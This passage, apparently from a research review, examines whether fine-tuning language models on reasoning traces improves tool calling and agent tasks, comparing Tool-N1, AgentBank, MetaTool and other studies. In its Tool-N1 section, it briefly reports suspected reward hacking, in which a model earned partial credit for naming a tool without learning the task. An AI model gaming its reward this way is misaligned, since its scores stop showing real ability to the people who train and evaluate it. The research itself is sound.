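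This is the best evidence here of a model copying what the examples do without learning why. In the paper, a "trace" is a sequence of calls that a program can replay and check, and the experiments compare different examples and training objectives. The result therefore doesn't show whether written reasons, such as "this payment can't be undone, so I should ask first", would have made the habit carry over.

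### Learning whether to call at all

The simplest shortcut is to make a call every time, whatever the request and the tool list.

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) produced this habit by accident in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*. They gave Llama-3-8B a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, and let it answer questions from two training sets. To teach the model good tool use from its own successes, they kept the runs in which it used a tool and answered correctly, then fine-tuned it on them.

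| Question set | Questions on which it used tools, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy after training on mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 14.5% → 67.0% | 75.8% → 65.9% | 75.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.2% → 75.2% | 64.2% → 48.6% | 64.6% |
| NQ-Open (questions put to Google) | 16.5% → 62.1% | 38.9% → 37.7% | 40.3% |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 36.2% → 84.8% | 34.2% → 35.0% | 35.7% |

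Tool use rose sharply on all four test sets, while accuracy fell on three of them, though only slightly on NQ-Open. The model could already answer many of the questions in those three sets without tools, so a search or a badly formed calculation could only make those answers worse. Searching is more useful on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects.

The mixed data in the last column also included runs in which the model answered correctly without a tool. After training on the mixed data, the model used tools on 34.7% of PopQA questions but only 6.6% of TriviaQA questions, and the loss of accuracy disappeared. The tools were the same in training and testing, so this study is about when to call tools, not how to handle new ones. The training runs also contained a written thought about whether a tool was necessary, but a model trained only on runs that used tools could always conclude that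 one was.

*MetaTool* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same fault in Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on the solutions collected for ToolLLM, which contain a thought at each step and never require the model to decline. The model correctly made no call in only 8.3% of cases on the part of BFCL where no available function fits the request, but scored 100% on the part where a suitable function exists.

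Training data can also teach a model not to call tools. Kovalenko and Redchych found that several widely used public datasets contain stock refusals, in which the assistant declines to call a tool. Including these refusals cut their model's score on one part of BFCL from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering them out brought it back to 84.8%. The model trained on the refusals still looked perfect on the office tasks, so a developer who tested only on those familiar tools would have missed the problem.

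### Cases where fine-tuning carried over

Other results suggest that fine-tuned models do more than repeat what they have seen. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) collected 3,571 working web services from 40 countries and wrote 17,540 tasks for them in 29 languages. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on most of these tasks and tested them on three benchmarks made by other researchers. Precision in tool selection, the share of the model's chosen tools that were correct, rose in all twelve comparisons, by 2.1 to 25.8 percentage points. For the 7-billion-parameter general model, it rose from 64.8% to 90.6% on one benchmark, 65.9% to 89.9% on another and 59.0% to 77.1% on the third.

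These gains are much larger than the one on RestBench, and they show that fine-tuning on one collection of tools can improve selection on others. Precision doesn't penalise a model for leaving out a tool it needed, so the figures may overstate performance on tasks that require several. More importantly, each training answer included a "thought" before the call. The result therefore supports fine-tuning on varied data with reasoning, but doesn't show how well the same data would have worked without it.

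One result in the study does favour models that write only calls. Zhang and Zhu tested 24 models on their own tasks before any fine-tuning. The best open model at selecting tools was watt-tool-8B, a specialised model that produces tools and parameters without reasoning. Its F1 score was 88.3%, compared with 85.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and 89.0% for GPT-4o. Only 5.5% of watt-tool-8B's outputs matched the expected format, because that format required reasoning.

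So a model can choose well among a broad range of real services without writing anything before the call. But ToolACE-8B, which also writes only calls, scored 69.9%. The two models were trained on different data from each other and from the reasoning models, and the training data for either may have included some of the services, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training without traces.

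Kovalenko and Redchych found that the benefits of fine-tuning on office tools partly transferred to unseen shopping tools. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 53% to 99% on similar office tasks, from 52% to 81% on new kinds of task with irrelevant tools added, and from 74% to 83% on the shopping tools. The gain shrank from 46 points to 29 and then to 9 as the tests moved further from the training data. The high starting score on the shopping tools partly limited the last gain, since it left only 26 points for improvement. The habit of asking for confirmation mostly did not transfer to the shopping tools.

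### Remedies that need no reasoning traces

Developers can discourage shortcuts by adding reasoning traces or by changing the examples so that shortcuts stop working. None of these studies compares the two methods on the same requests. Several of the changes were also tested on data that already contained reasoning, so they may work alongside traces as well as in place of them.

**More varied tools.** GenTool's pairs vary the tool list for a fixed request, and Zhang and Zhu's collection varies the tools themselves. But more examples are not always better. When He and colleagues grouped unseen tools by the number of related training examples, accuracy rose from 82% to 98%, then dropped to about 84% once there were more than 2,000 examples. They suspect that too many near-duplicates lead the model to rely on surface similarity. However, the groups contain different tools, so some may have been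 harder.

Training examples in which the model should make no call need the same variety. Kovalenko and Redchych found that teaching a model to decline when a tool was missing did not teach it to decline requests unrelated to its tools. They had to include examples of unrelated requests, which made the model somewhat worse at asking for confirmation.

Tool names can be masked or randomised in training as well as in tests. `convert_currency` might become `f_83` in one training record and `q_x2` in the next. The model can no longer succeed by associating a request with a familiar name, so it has to find the description that fits the request and copy the name attached to it. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, Hammer's developers adopted this method after finding that models overfit to the naming conventions in their training data.

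Masking tool names depends on having descriptions that are good enough to choose by. Guo and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the original descriptions in their study of media and finance tools explained when to use the tool and when to use another. When descriptions lack this guidance, masking the names could remove the most useful information the model has. Masking also doesn't prevent a model from always calling some tool or from learning shortcuts based on words in the descriptions.

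**Exercises on what tools do.** MetaTool adds questions about the tools themselves to the usual examples of solved tasks. One of its test environments has a tool, `Swap`, that exchanges two neighbouring letters, and another, `Add`, that appends a letter and its successor. Starting from "ab", `Swap('a')` gives "ba". From this single step Wang and colleagues can generate six kinds of exercise:

- predict the result from the starting string and the call
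- find the call that turns "ab" into "ba"
- work out the starting string from the call and the result
- decide whether a given call is possible
- decide whether any single call could produce a given string
- work out what would have happened if the call had been `Add('c')` (the answer is "abcd")

A program can produce these exercises by running the tools, without expert solutions. On three planning tasks, a model trained on solutions alone solved an average of 12.3% of problems, compared with 33.2% for one trained on both solutions and exercises. A model trained on exercises alone averaged 18.8%, also higher than with solutions alone. This suggests that models learn little about how the tools work from recorded solutions, even when, as here, every action comes with a thought. However, the thoughts came from templates and may have been less informative than a capable teacher's reasoning.

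The 20.9-point gain was measured on the same tools used in training, and the combined training set was larger than the set of solutions alone. On ToolBench, the ToolLLM project's test set, which includes new tools, the exercises raised the average pass rate from 37.2% to 45.9%. For tasks that need one tool, the gain was 10.4 points on new instructions, 6.9 on new categories of tool and only 2.8 on new tools within known categories. Each group has 200 instructions, so the last gain amounts to about six of them. On BFCL tasks that offer several functions for one request, the score fell from 64.0% to 55.0% in one set and rose from 34.9% to 50.1% in another. The exercises clearly helped with familiar tools, but their effect on choosing among unfamiliar ones is less certain.

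**Examples of what tools return.** ToolMaster's training examples begin with trial calls, in which the teacher runs a tool on a sample input. It then uses what it learns from the result to solve the task. With `fx_quote`, an agent could request a quote for one pound to learn the direction of the conversion before it handles the user's 80. In a comparison without reinforcement learning, removing the trials from the training data lowered the average success rate on StableToolBench from 59.7% to 55.4%. The examples contained reasoning in both cases, but the method doesn't require it, since a record could consist of a trial call, its result and the final call.

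Trial calls give the model information that tool descriptions may lack, and they still work when a tool changes after training, but they take extra time. They are harmless when a tool only returns a quote, but unsuitable when its effects can't be reversed, as with a payment or an email. The ToolMaster paper recommends safeguards or an isolated test environment for such tools.

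## Comparisons on single tool calls with matched training data

A researcher can measure what reasoning traces add by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same requests and correct calls, and including the traces for only one copy. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison while developing Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1 (Tool-N1), a series of tool-calling models from NVIDIA.

### The Tool-N1 experiment

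The requests came from ToolACE, a synthetic collection that covers 26,507 tools. For each request, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning and then a call. Zhang and colleagues kept an answer only if its format and call were both correct, which left 5,518 single-turn examples. R1 did not see the correct call in advance, so its traces are not post-hoc rationales.

The student was a Qwen2.5-Instruct model. One version learned from the traces and calls, and another from the calls alone. Other versions learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes several responses to each request and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained reasoning and a call in the required format, and the call matched the reference in tool name and every argument; otherwise it earned 0. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, and the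 model had no example traces to copy.

The RL algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same request and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If three of five responses succeed, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success scores +0.82 and each failure −1.22. If all five succeed or all five fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

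The table gives accuracy on BFCL in per cent. Researchers wrote or generated the synthetic requests, and the real-user requests came from BFCL's users.

| Training | Examples used | Synthetic | Real-user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-only SFT | Half | 85.94 | 76.09 | 81.02 |
| Call-only SFT | All | 86.40 | 76.54 | 81.47 |
| Trace SFT | Half | 86.40 | 76.61 | 81.50 |
| Trace SFT | All | 87.54 | 77.87 | 82.71 |
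| Trace SFT, then RL | Half for each stage | 88.19 | 78.16 | 83.17 |
| RL alone | Half | 87.12 | 78.90 | 83.01 |
| RL alone | All | 88.23 | 78.24 | 83.24 |

With all the examples, traces raised the average score by 1.24 points (1.14 on synthetic requests and 1.33 on real-user requests). Zhang and colleagues call this a "limited additional benefit", which is a fair description of the score. But in this comparison, adding traces helped at least as much as doubling the number of examples. Training on half the examples with traces did as well as training on all of them without traces, while doubling the call-only data added only 0.45 points.

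The paper also applies different standards to similar gaps. Trace SFT beat call-only SFT by 1.24 points, out of the 1.77 points between call-only SFT and RL. RL alone beat trace SFT by the remaining 0.53 points, which Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence for RL.

### How much weight the gain can bear

The results table reports no error bars or repeated runs. BFCL's real-user part has about 1,350 requests of the kind tested here, so the 1.33-point gain there amounts to 18 more correct answers. The uncertainty of that gain depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that happens on a tenth of the requests, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and the gain is about one and a half standard errors. Differences between training runs would add to that uncertainty. Doubling the RL data lowered the real-user score by 0.66 points, which may reflect how much these results vary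 by chance. But the traces helped on both kinds of request and at both data sizes, so a small real benefit is more likely than none.

The paper doesn't break down the SFT results by type of task, so it is harder to say what improved. The traces might have helped mainly with filling in arguments. The tests also leave out requests that no function fits.

The results also don't separate tools that appeared in training from new ones. BFCL and ToolACE are different collections, but some of their tools may be similar, and the paper doesn't measure the overlap. The experiment therefore can't test whether the traces' advantage grows on unfamiliar tools. The advantage was almost the same on real-user requests as on the other requests, but that comparison can't replace a test on unfamiliar tools.

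The prompt may have put the call-only model at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used one prompt for producing traces, training and testing, and it told the model to reason before each call. The call-only model therefore learned from examples that didn't follow the prompt. In a test reported in *Libtt* (2026), a paper on software for Tenstorrent's AI chips, a prompt change gained twice as much as the traces did in Tool-N1. Training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on ToolACE calls alone raised its BFCL average from 64.8% to 88.5%, and a prompt that matched the format of the training data then raised it to 91.0% without further training. But Tool-N1's training and test prompts matched each other, so its call-only model wouldn't have had exactly this loss.

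The two SFT versions also had equal numbers of examples, but the version with traces had more text to learn from. In the dataset behind *FunReason* (2025), another tool-calling project, traces average 351 tokens and calls average 31. At those lengths, a model trained on traces and calls imitates about twelve times as many tokens as one trained on calls alone. The extra text is part of what the comparison tests, but it also makes training cost more, and a developer could spend that money on more examples of calls instead.

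Filtering by R1's answers may instead have biased the comparison against reasoning. It removed requests that R1 got wrong, which were probably harder on average, and reasoning might help most on harder requests. Call-only training doesn't need the filter, since the dataset already contains the calls.

### Reasoning as a requirement in reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the reward. For these runs, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a larger dataset that also included xLAM, a collection of 60,000 single-turn examples.

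| Reward | Synthetic | Real-user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, reasoning required | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| All or nothing, reasoning not required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |
| Partial credit for the reasoning format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Partial credit for the format and the tool's name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |

Dropping the requirement to reason cut the real-user score by 4.14 points, about three times the gain from reasoning traces in SFT. Zhang and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning is crucial. However, a model rewarded for reasoning during training also reasons during the test, so the gain may come entirely from writing out its reasoning at that point.

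Without the requirement, RL averaged 81.94, close to the 81.47 for call-only SFT, which was trained on far fewer examples. The comparison is loose because the data differed, but it suggests that much of RL's advantage in Tool-N1 came from the reasoning.

Adding partial credit for naming the right tool lowered the real-user score from 79.64 to 76.61. Zhang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model earns the partial credit without learning to complete the task.

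RL's lead over SFT may also depend on the model and on how well each method was tuned. Zhang and colleagues searched for good RL settings but give no comparable details for SFT. Their RL-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1 on synthetic requests and 76.2 on real-user ones. ToolACE-8B, a call-only model built on the same Llama model but trained on different data, was at least competitive, scoring 87.54 and 78.59.

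Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, tested this more systematically on six Qwen3 models and three datasets. Call-only SFT did best in 15 of 18 cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, RL did best in 29 of 54 cases, but its average lead over SFT was under one point. Neither the prompt nor the reward asked for reasoning, so the study doesn't test traces. It does show how much the SFT baseline depends on which weights are trained. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% on xLAM when only a small set of added weights was trained and 80.4% when all the weights were updated, a gap six times the gain from traces in Tool-N1.

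### The "pseudo reasoning" objection

Zhang and colleagues argue that traces seemed to matter little in SFT because a student that copies a teacher's traces learns what reasoning looks like without learning to make the decisions. They think traces seemed to matter a lot in RL because RL favours whatever reasoning leads the model being trained to correct calls. They don't test this explanation by examining the students' traces. They base the claim about imitation on *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions about images.

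Chen and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic. The average score of one 3-billion-parameter model fell from 31.8 to 21.6 after 25,000 examples, and to 12.7 after 126,000. The models copied R1's expressions of hesitation and apparent insight, often in reasoning that was long and wrong. Models trained with SFT before RL also scored 12.7% lower on average than those trained with RL alone.

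These losses are large but are weak evidence about tool calls. R1 can't process images, so it reasoned from written captions, and another model then edited out the references to them. The student therefore had to imitate conclusions drawn from captions it never saw, whereas in Tool-N1 the teacher and student were given the same request and tool list. Chen and colleagues also had no group trained on answers alone, so their results don't show whether the traces or fine-tuning itself caused the losses. Tool-N1 did include such a group, and the traces helped.

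A student model could still score higher while writing text that only resembles reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches models to reason or mostly to imitate the surface form of reasoning.

The sample outputs in the Tool-N1 paper give some reason to doubt that RL avoids the problem. When a user asks for a hair stylist in Lafayette, the trace names a tool and the city argument it needs, but compares no alternatives. Another request asks how far a drone flies from (5, 7) to (10, 15) and then to (20, 25). In the trace, the model correctly plans to add the lengths of the two legs, but it then calls `math.hypot` three times, once with the coordinates of each point, which gives the points' distances from the origin. It should have used the differences between successive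 points, (5, 8) and (10, 10). Two examples can't show how often such problems occur.

### Reasoning in fixed steps

If imitated reasoning is shallow because it wanders, a fixed procedure might help. Dang and colleagues designed a template with seven steps:

1. Identify the functions that might fit the request.
2. Decide whether any of them is relevant.
3. Examine the documentation of the relevant ones.
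4. Extract the parameter values from the request.
5. Convert values to the required types.
6. Draft the call.
7. Check it against the documentation and the request.

They fine-tuned four models on ToolACE in three ways: on calls alone, on calls with free-form reasoning, and on calls with reasoning that follows the template. The test prompt omits the template, so the models can follow its steps only if they learned them in training. Each table cell gives the scores for call-only, free-form and template training, in that order. "Whether to call" consists mostly of requests that no available function fits.

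| Model | Synthetic calls | Real-user calls | Whether to call | BFCL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 / 82.7 / 84.6 | 63.2 / 63.1 / 63.7 | 59.9 / 75.8 / 75.6 | 72.2 / 74.7 / 75.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.4 / 79.4 / 81.2 | 64.3 / 59.0 / 59.9 | 46.5 / 64.1 / 70.1 | 66.5 / 69.2 / 71.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.0 / 84.5 / 86.8 | 63.8 / 68.9 / 68.5 | 77.5 / 77.6 / 78.3 | 76.4 / 77.7 / 78.6 |
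| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.1 / 87.0 / 88.7 | 67.2 / 68.8 / 69.2 | 77.5 / 79.3 / 79.2 | 78.6 / 79.5 / 79.8 |

Template training had the best average for every model. Across the four models, it beat call-only training by 2.9 points and free-form reasoning by 1.0. On Qwen2.5-14B, it beat call-only training by 1.2 points, similar to the gain in Tool-N1, which used the same model family and data source. The similarity is partly coincidental because the two averages cover different kinds of task.

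Template training made Mistral-7B, one of the two smaller models, less accurate on both synthetic and real-user calls. Its average rose only because it became much better at recognising when not to call. Llama-3.1-8B, the other smaller model, showed almost the same pattern, but with a small gain on real-user calls. Tool-N1 counted only tasks that require a call, and on those Mistral-7B would have scored lower with traces. The two larger models also improved at making calls, by 4.7 and 2.0 points on real-user requests.

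The template may help the model decline to call a function when none fits, because the second step explicitly requires it to check whether any function is relevant. For Mistral-7B, call-only training lowered the score for deciding whether to call from 64.3% to 46.5%, while template training raised it to 70.1%.

Traces may not be the only way to get this benefit. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned a model without traces and found that it often called a function when a request matched the function's topic but not its purpose. The training data contained no such near misses. After they added some, the model scored higher on the BFCL average than it had before fine-tuning, which none of their other versions did. Neither study compares traces with near-miss examples, so it is unclear which requires fewer resources.

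Part of the gain from trace training also comes from learning to reason in a usable format. Before any fine-tuning, asking Qwen2.5-14B to think step by step cut its BFCL average from 77.3% to 62.3%. After fine-tuning on free-form traces, it scored 79.5% while writing out its reasoning. Call-only training did nearly as well, at 78.6%, but developers who want a model to explain its calls would still value the improvement.

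### How well the template study controls the data

Dang and colleagues' traces are post-hoc rationales. GPT-4o-mini wrote them after being shown the correct call and told to write as if it hadn't seen it. A filter then checked whether a model given the trace could produce the correct call, and 94% of the examples passed. A trace that already contained a draft of the call could pass easily, even if its reasoning was poor.

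The call-only baseline is also unstable. In a side experiment, Dang and colleagues tried two other templates, and each left a slightly different set of examples after filtering. Mistral-7B's overall scores after call-only training on the three versions of the data were 66.4%, 64.7% and 47.7%. With traces, they were 68.6%, 69.9% and 60.6%. Traces helped in all three cases, but the gain ranged from 2.2 to 12.9 points.

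The results for Llama-3.1-8B have a similar problem. The call-only model scores 69.7% in the main results but 62.8% in the side experiment. The template-trained model scores 74.1%, so the gain from traces is either 4.4 or 11.3 points, and its direction is more reliable than its size.

Nexus, a second benchmark with many cybersecurity tools, gives a rough idea of how well the training transfers to another collection of tools. Template training beat call-only training on all four models, by 0.4, 1.4, 6.0 and 1.3 points in the order of the table. More than half of Mistral-Nemo's 6-point gain came from one of the eight groups of tasks, where its score rose from 34.6% to 64.1%. Mistral-7B scored slightly lower after training on free-form reasoning than after call-only training.

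On Nexus, some models did better before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B scored 40.8% with the template in its prompt and 37.1% after fine-tuning on data that followed the template. Dang and colleagues suspect that ToolACE has too few examples in which one call supplies the input to another. The traces reduced the damage from narrow data but didn't prevent it. Like the BFCL results, these don't separate familiar tools from new ones.

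### The Arabic study

*From Language to Action in Arabic* reports the most striking score for a model that reasons before calling, but that score is also the hardest to interpret. Nacar and colleagues first trained a very small model, with 270 million parameters, on about 41,000 Arabic requests and their calls. Its accuracy in naming the right function ranged from 62% to 76% across dialects. One typical mistake was answering a bank transfer request with `convert_currency`, which the researchers attribute to the words about money that both kinds of request share.

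They then trained this model further on 12,000 examples with reasoning before the call. The new version scored 99.2% on 240 test cases, with perfect arguments. The gap between this score and the call-only model's 62% to 76% doesn't show how much reasoning helped, because the call-only scores come from the full test set of 5,079 requests or its clean portion. The paper gives no call-only score for the 240 cases. If those cases were easier, the call-only model might have done well on them too.

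The training wasn't matched either. The reasoning version started from the finished call-only model, so it had three more passes over 12,000 examples. It also trained on extra examples of requests that need no tool, and it updated only about 5% as many weights as full fine-tuning would. Any of these differences could have affected the result. Both versions trained on the same 27 tools that appear in the test, so even a fair comparison would have covered only familiar tools. Nacar and colleagues call the reasoning version exploratory and recommend the call-only model for production.

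## Comparisons on multi-step agent tasks, seen and unseen

In Tool-N1, reasoning traces raised the average score by only 1.24 points, but each test request took a single turn. On a longer task, an agent reads the result of one action before it chooses the next, so an early mistake can ruin every later step. Researchers who train agents for longer tasks also tend to test them on kinds of task that were missing from the training data. A few have repeated the training without the reasoning traces, and in one prominent case almost all of the drop in performance was on the new kinds of task.

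### The AgentBank experiment

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTBANK*, collected more than 50,000 agent runs from 16 tasks, which cover question answering, mathematics, programming, using websites and acting in simulated homes. The runs average 3.9 turns. Some tasks come with tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a Python interpreter, while the web and household tasks give the agent a fixed set of actions.

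Earlier projects had GPT-4 attempt each task and kept only the successful runs, which left mostly easy examples. One project discarded more than 90% of its runs. To keep harder examples in AgentBank, Song and colleagues obtained the correct actions first. On some tasks where GPT-4 failed, they gave it the failed run and the right answer and had it try again. On others, they converted published solutions into actions or used a search algorithm to find the best sequence. A language model, usually GPT-3.5, then wrote a rationale for each action, so most of the reasoning in AgentBank is post-hoc.

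They fine-tuned three models on these runs, mixed with some general conversation and code. The loss covered both the rationales and the actions. They then trained the same models without the rationales. The held-in test has new problems from nine tasks in the training collection, and the held-out test has five other tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Held-in, with rationales | Held-in, without | Held-out, with rationales | Held-out, without |
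|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.6 | 41.2 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2 | 45.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 45.4 | 43.6 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

Removing the rationales changed the held-in averages by less than 2 points, with Mistral-7B improving slightly, but lowered the held-out averages by 6.7, 2.5 and 4.3 points. For all three models, the advantage of trace training was larger on new tasks than on familiar ones, by 2.5 to 6.3 points. We would expect this if traces teach decisions that a model can reuse. A developer who ran only the held-in tests would have seen little benefit from the rationales.

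Training without rationales still improved performance on held-out tasks. Llama-2 scored 5.5 on these tasks before fine-tuning, 22.8 after training without rationales and 29.5 after training with them. Nearly three quarters of the total gain was achieved without rationales, although part of that may come from learning to write actions in a valid format.

Song and colleagues think that agents trained without rationales imitate the style of the training runs and overfit to the held-in tasks. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the agents trained on rationales also wrote rationales during the test. The advantage could therefore come from working through an unfamiliar task in writing. On a familiar task, a model may know the right action well enough not to need to do this.

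The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each held-out task has between 100 and 460 test cases, so chance could easily move the difference between two averages by about 2 points. Llama-2's loss is well beyond that, but Mistral-7B's is not. The paper gives only averages for this comparison, so it is unclear whether Llama-2's total loss of 33.5 points came from all five tasks or almost entirely from one.

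Rationales from a weaker model may have worked as well as those from a stronger one. When Song and colleagues trained agents on rationales from GPT-4 and from GPT-3.5, the agents scored 58.5 and 58.8, respectively, on a database task and 63.4 and 63.2 on a shopping task. But both tasks were held-in, and on such tasks, leaving out rationales made little difference on average. The comparison doesn't show whether better rationales would help on new tasks.

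Later work suggests that how rationales are written does matter. *CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to reconstruct the reasoning behind each recorded action from the action itself and the history of the run before it. Developers often need such reconstructions because proprietary models' reasoning is usually hidden and records of human behaviour contain none. Models trained on these reconstructions did better on several agent benchmarks than models trained on those from competing methods.

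### New tasks are not always new tools

AgentBank's held-out tasks differ from the training tasks in several ways, and only some of them involve unfamiliar tools.

| Held-out task | What the agent does | Closest match in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | Answers questions that combine several facts | Similar questions, with a search engine |
| TheoremQA | Applies theorems from mathematics, science and finance | Competition mathematics, with the same two tools (Python and Wikipedia) |
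| IC-Bash | Carries out requests in a computer terminal | Requests to a MySQL database |
| MiniWoB++ | Completes small tasks on over 100 web pages | Shopping and other web tasks |
| ScienceWorld | Runs elementary science experiments in a text-based world | Household tasks in text-based worlds |

TheoremQA tests whether an agent can apply familiar tools to new problems. A similar test for the currency agent would be planning a week's spending in Japan with the same `convert_currency` tool. IC-Bash is closer to a test of unfamiliar tools, because terminal commands differ from database queries. Song and colleagues averaged the scores from all five tasks, so the lost points could reflect weaker planning, weaker use of unfamiliar tools, or both.

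Every test prompt also included one worked example of the task, so the agent saw how to use the actions even when they were new. An agent given only a tool-list entry, as in the `fx_quote` example, has less information about how to use the tool.

### A newer test with entirely new tools

Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Simulate to Generalize*, using a much newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and testing it on tools that were not used in training.

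The researchers began with twelve broad domains, such as finance and travel. Language models generated 65 applications for these domains, with 1,062 functions, and wrote tasks that required them. A teacher agent then worked through the tasks, while a language model simulated the software by producing a plausible result for each call. The simulator had to keep its results consistent. In one example, the agent removes the two items that cost more than $20 from a food-delivery cart, and the next listing of the cart shows only the other three. An automated judge assessed each completed run three times, and the researchers kept the runs with mostly positive verdicts, about 13,500 in total.

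The reasoning in these runs came from the teacher as it worked, so it isn't post-hoc like most of AgentBank's.

The tests used two existing benchmarks whose applications are absent from the training data. AppWorld has nine everyday applications with 457 functions, and an average task needs ten different functions and 45 calls. OfficeBench has eight office applications with 20 functions. Removing the reasoning from the training data lowered scores by 18.4 and 20.5 points on the two parts of AppWorld, and by 14.0 and 17.7 points on the two parts of OfficeBench.

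These losses are several times as large as those in AgentBank. One likely reason is that the tasks are longer. An agent that makes 45 calls has many more chances to lose track of what it is doing than one that takes four turns. Another possible reason is that Qwen3.5-9B could already reason much better than Llama-2 before fine-tuning. Training it on runs without reasoning may have suppressed that ability, in which case the comparison partly measures the harm from call-only training.

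This is the most relevant result so far for a developer who wants an agent to use unfamiliar software over many steps. The AppWorld figures are more reliable than the OfficeBench ones because they cover 585 tasks instead of 72. But the comparison doesn't include a test on the 65 training applications, where reasoning might have helped just as much. The result therefore supports trace training in general but doesn't confirm that its advantage grows when the tools are new.

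### Shoppers on one website

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, found gains from reasoning traces on tasks in the same domain as the training data. They used records of 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers. At each point in a session, a model is given the pages and actions so far and predicts the customer's next action, which can be a click, a search or closing the window. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the customer's action exactly, including the words of a search.

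The records don't include the customers' reasons for their actions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasons afterwards based on the page and the action, using recordings of real shoppers thinking aloud as examples. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without these reasoning traces and tested them on sessions not in the training data. The final column gives each model's score for predicting whether a session will end in a purchase.

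| Model | Correct next action, without and with traces | Relative gain | Purchase F1, without and with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% → 17.26% | 3.54% | 26.92% → 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% → 15.84% | 11.79% | 17.99% → 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% → 15.77% | 69.39% | 4.73% → 33.99% |

The relative gains make the effect look larger than it is. In absolute terms, traces added 0.6, 1.7 and 6.5 points to next-action accuracy. The smallest model gained the most, largely because it scored so low without traces. Only about 14% of the sessions in the dataset end in a purchase. If the test set has the same proportion, a model that predicted a purchase every time would get an F1 of about 24%, far above Llama's 4.73%.

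In a second dataset, of 51 shoppers, reasoning traces raised Qwen2.5-7B's next-action accuracy from 32.04% to 35.14%. So the benefit isn't limited to one dataset, though both datasets concern online shopping.

During the test, the trace-trained models received Claude's explanations of all the customer's earlier actions in the session, while the models trained without traces received only the pages and actions. An explanation such as "I'm looking for options with high ratings" might reveal what the customer wants. Some of the gain may therefore come from having Claude's explanations in the input rather than from what the smaller model learned during training.

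Predicting a shopper's actions also differs from choosing a tool on the shopper's behalf. When one customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the fine-tuned Qwen model correctly predicted the second search. An assistant should have used the correct spelling in the first search. Lu and colleagues also say that their traces aim to improve predictions, not to describe how people think. Their results are good evidence that written reasons can help a model fit sequences of actions, but weaker evidence that such reasons help a model interpret requests.

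The results also don't contradict AgentBank, where rationales hardly mattered on familiar tasks. Human shoppers' actions are much less predictable than the correct solutions in AgentBank, so a model can't learn one right action for each situation.

### New rooms and tasks in a simulated home

*Embodied CoT Distillation From LLM To Off-the-shelf Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies very small models that plan household chores in ALFRED, a simulated home. The training data came from 312 expert runs. The tests become progressively less familiar, from the training tasks themselves to new tasks in new rooms.

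Their study includes End2End, a method that predicts the next action directly from the situation, without reasoning. SCoTD trains the model on reasoning from a larger model. DEDER, the researchers' own system, also uses reasoning but has a different structure. All three use GPT-2, a 2019 model, in the table, and the figures are the percentages of tasks completed.

| Method | Training tasks | Irrelevant objects moved | All objects moved | New tasks and rooms |
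|---|---|---|---|---|
| End2End (no reasoning) | 33.1 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| SCoTD (reasoning) | 55.8 | 51.8 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| DEDER (reasoning, two models) | 100.0 | 81.8 | 52.7 | 40.3 |

Unlike in AgentBank, reasoning helped even on the training tasks. Without it, GPT-2 completed only a third of the tasks it had trained on, so it can't have memorized all the right actions.

Whether the advantage of reasoning grows in new settings depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, SCoTD's lead over End2End is nearly the same on the training tasks (22.7) as on new tasks in new rooms (24.2). But End2End's success rate fell to a tenth of its training-task level, while SCoTD's fell to half. The proportions are more informative because End2End's score on the new tasks, 3.4%, could hardly be lower. However, these proportions rest on very few successes by End2End.

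Reasoning explains only part of DEDER's larger lead. One small model answers seven questions about the situation, including the goal, which objects matter, what the agent has done and what it should do next. A second model chooses the action from these answers. The system also maintains a graph of facts about the home, such as "apple, on, table", which helps it keep track of its surroundings.

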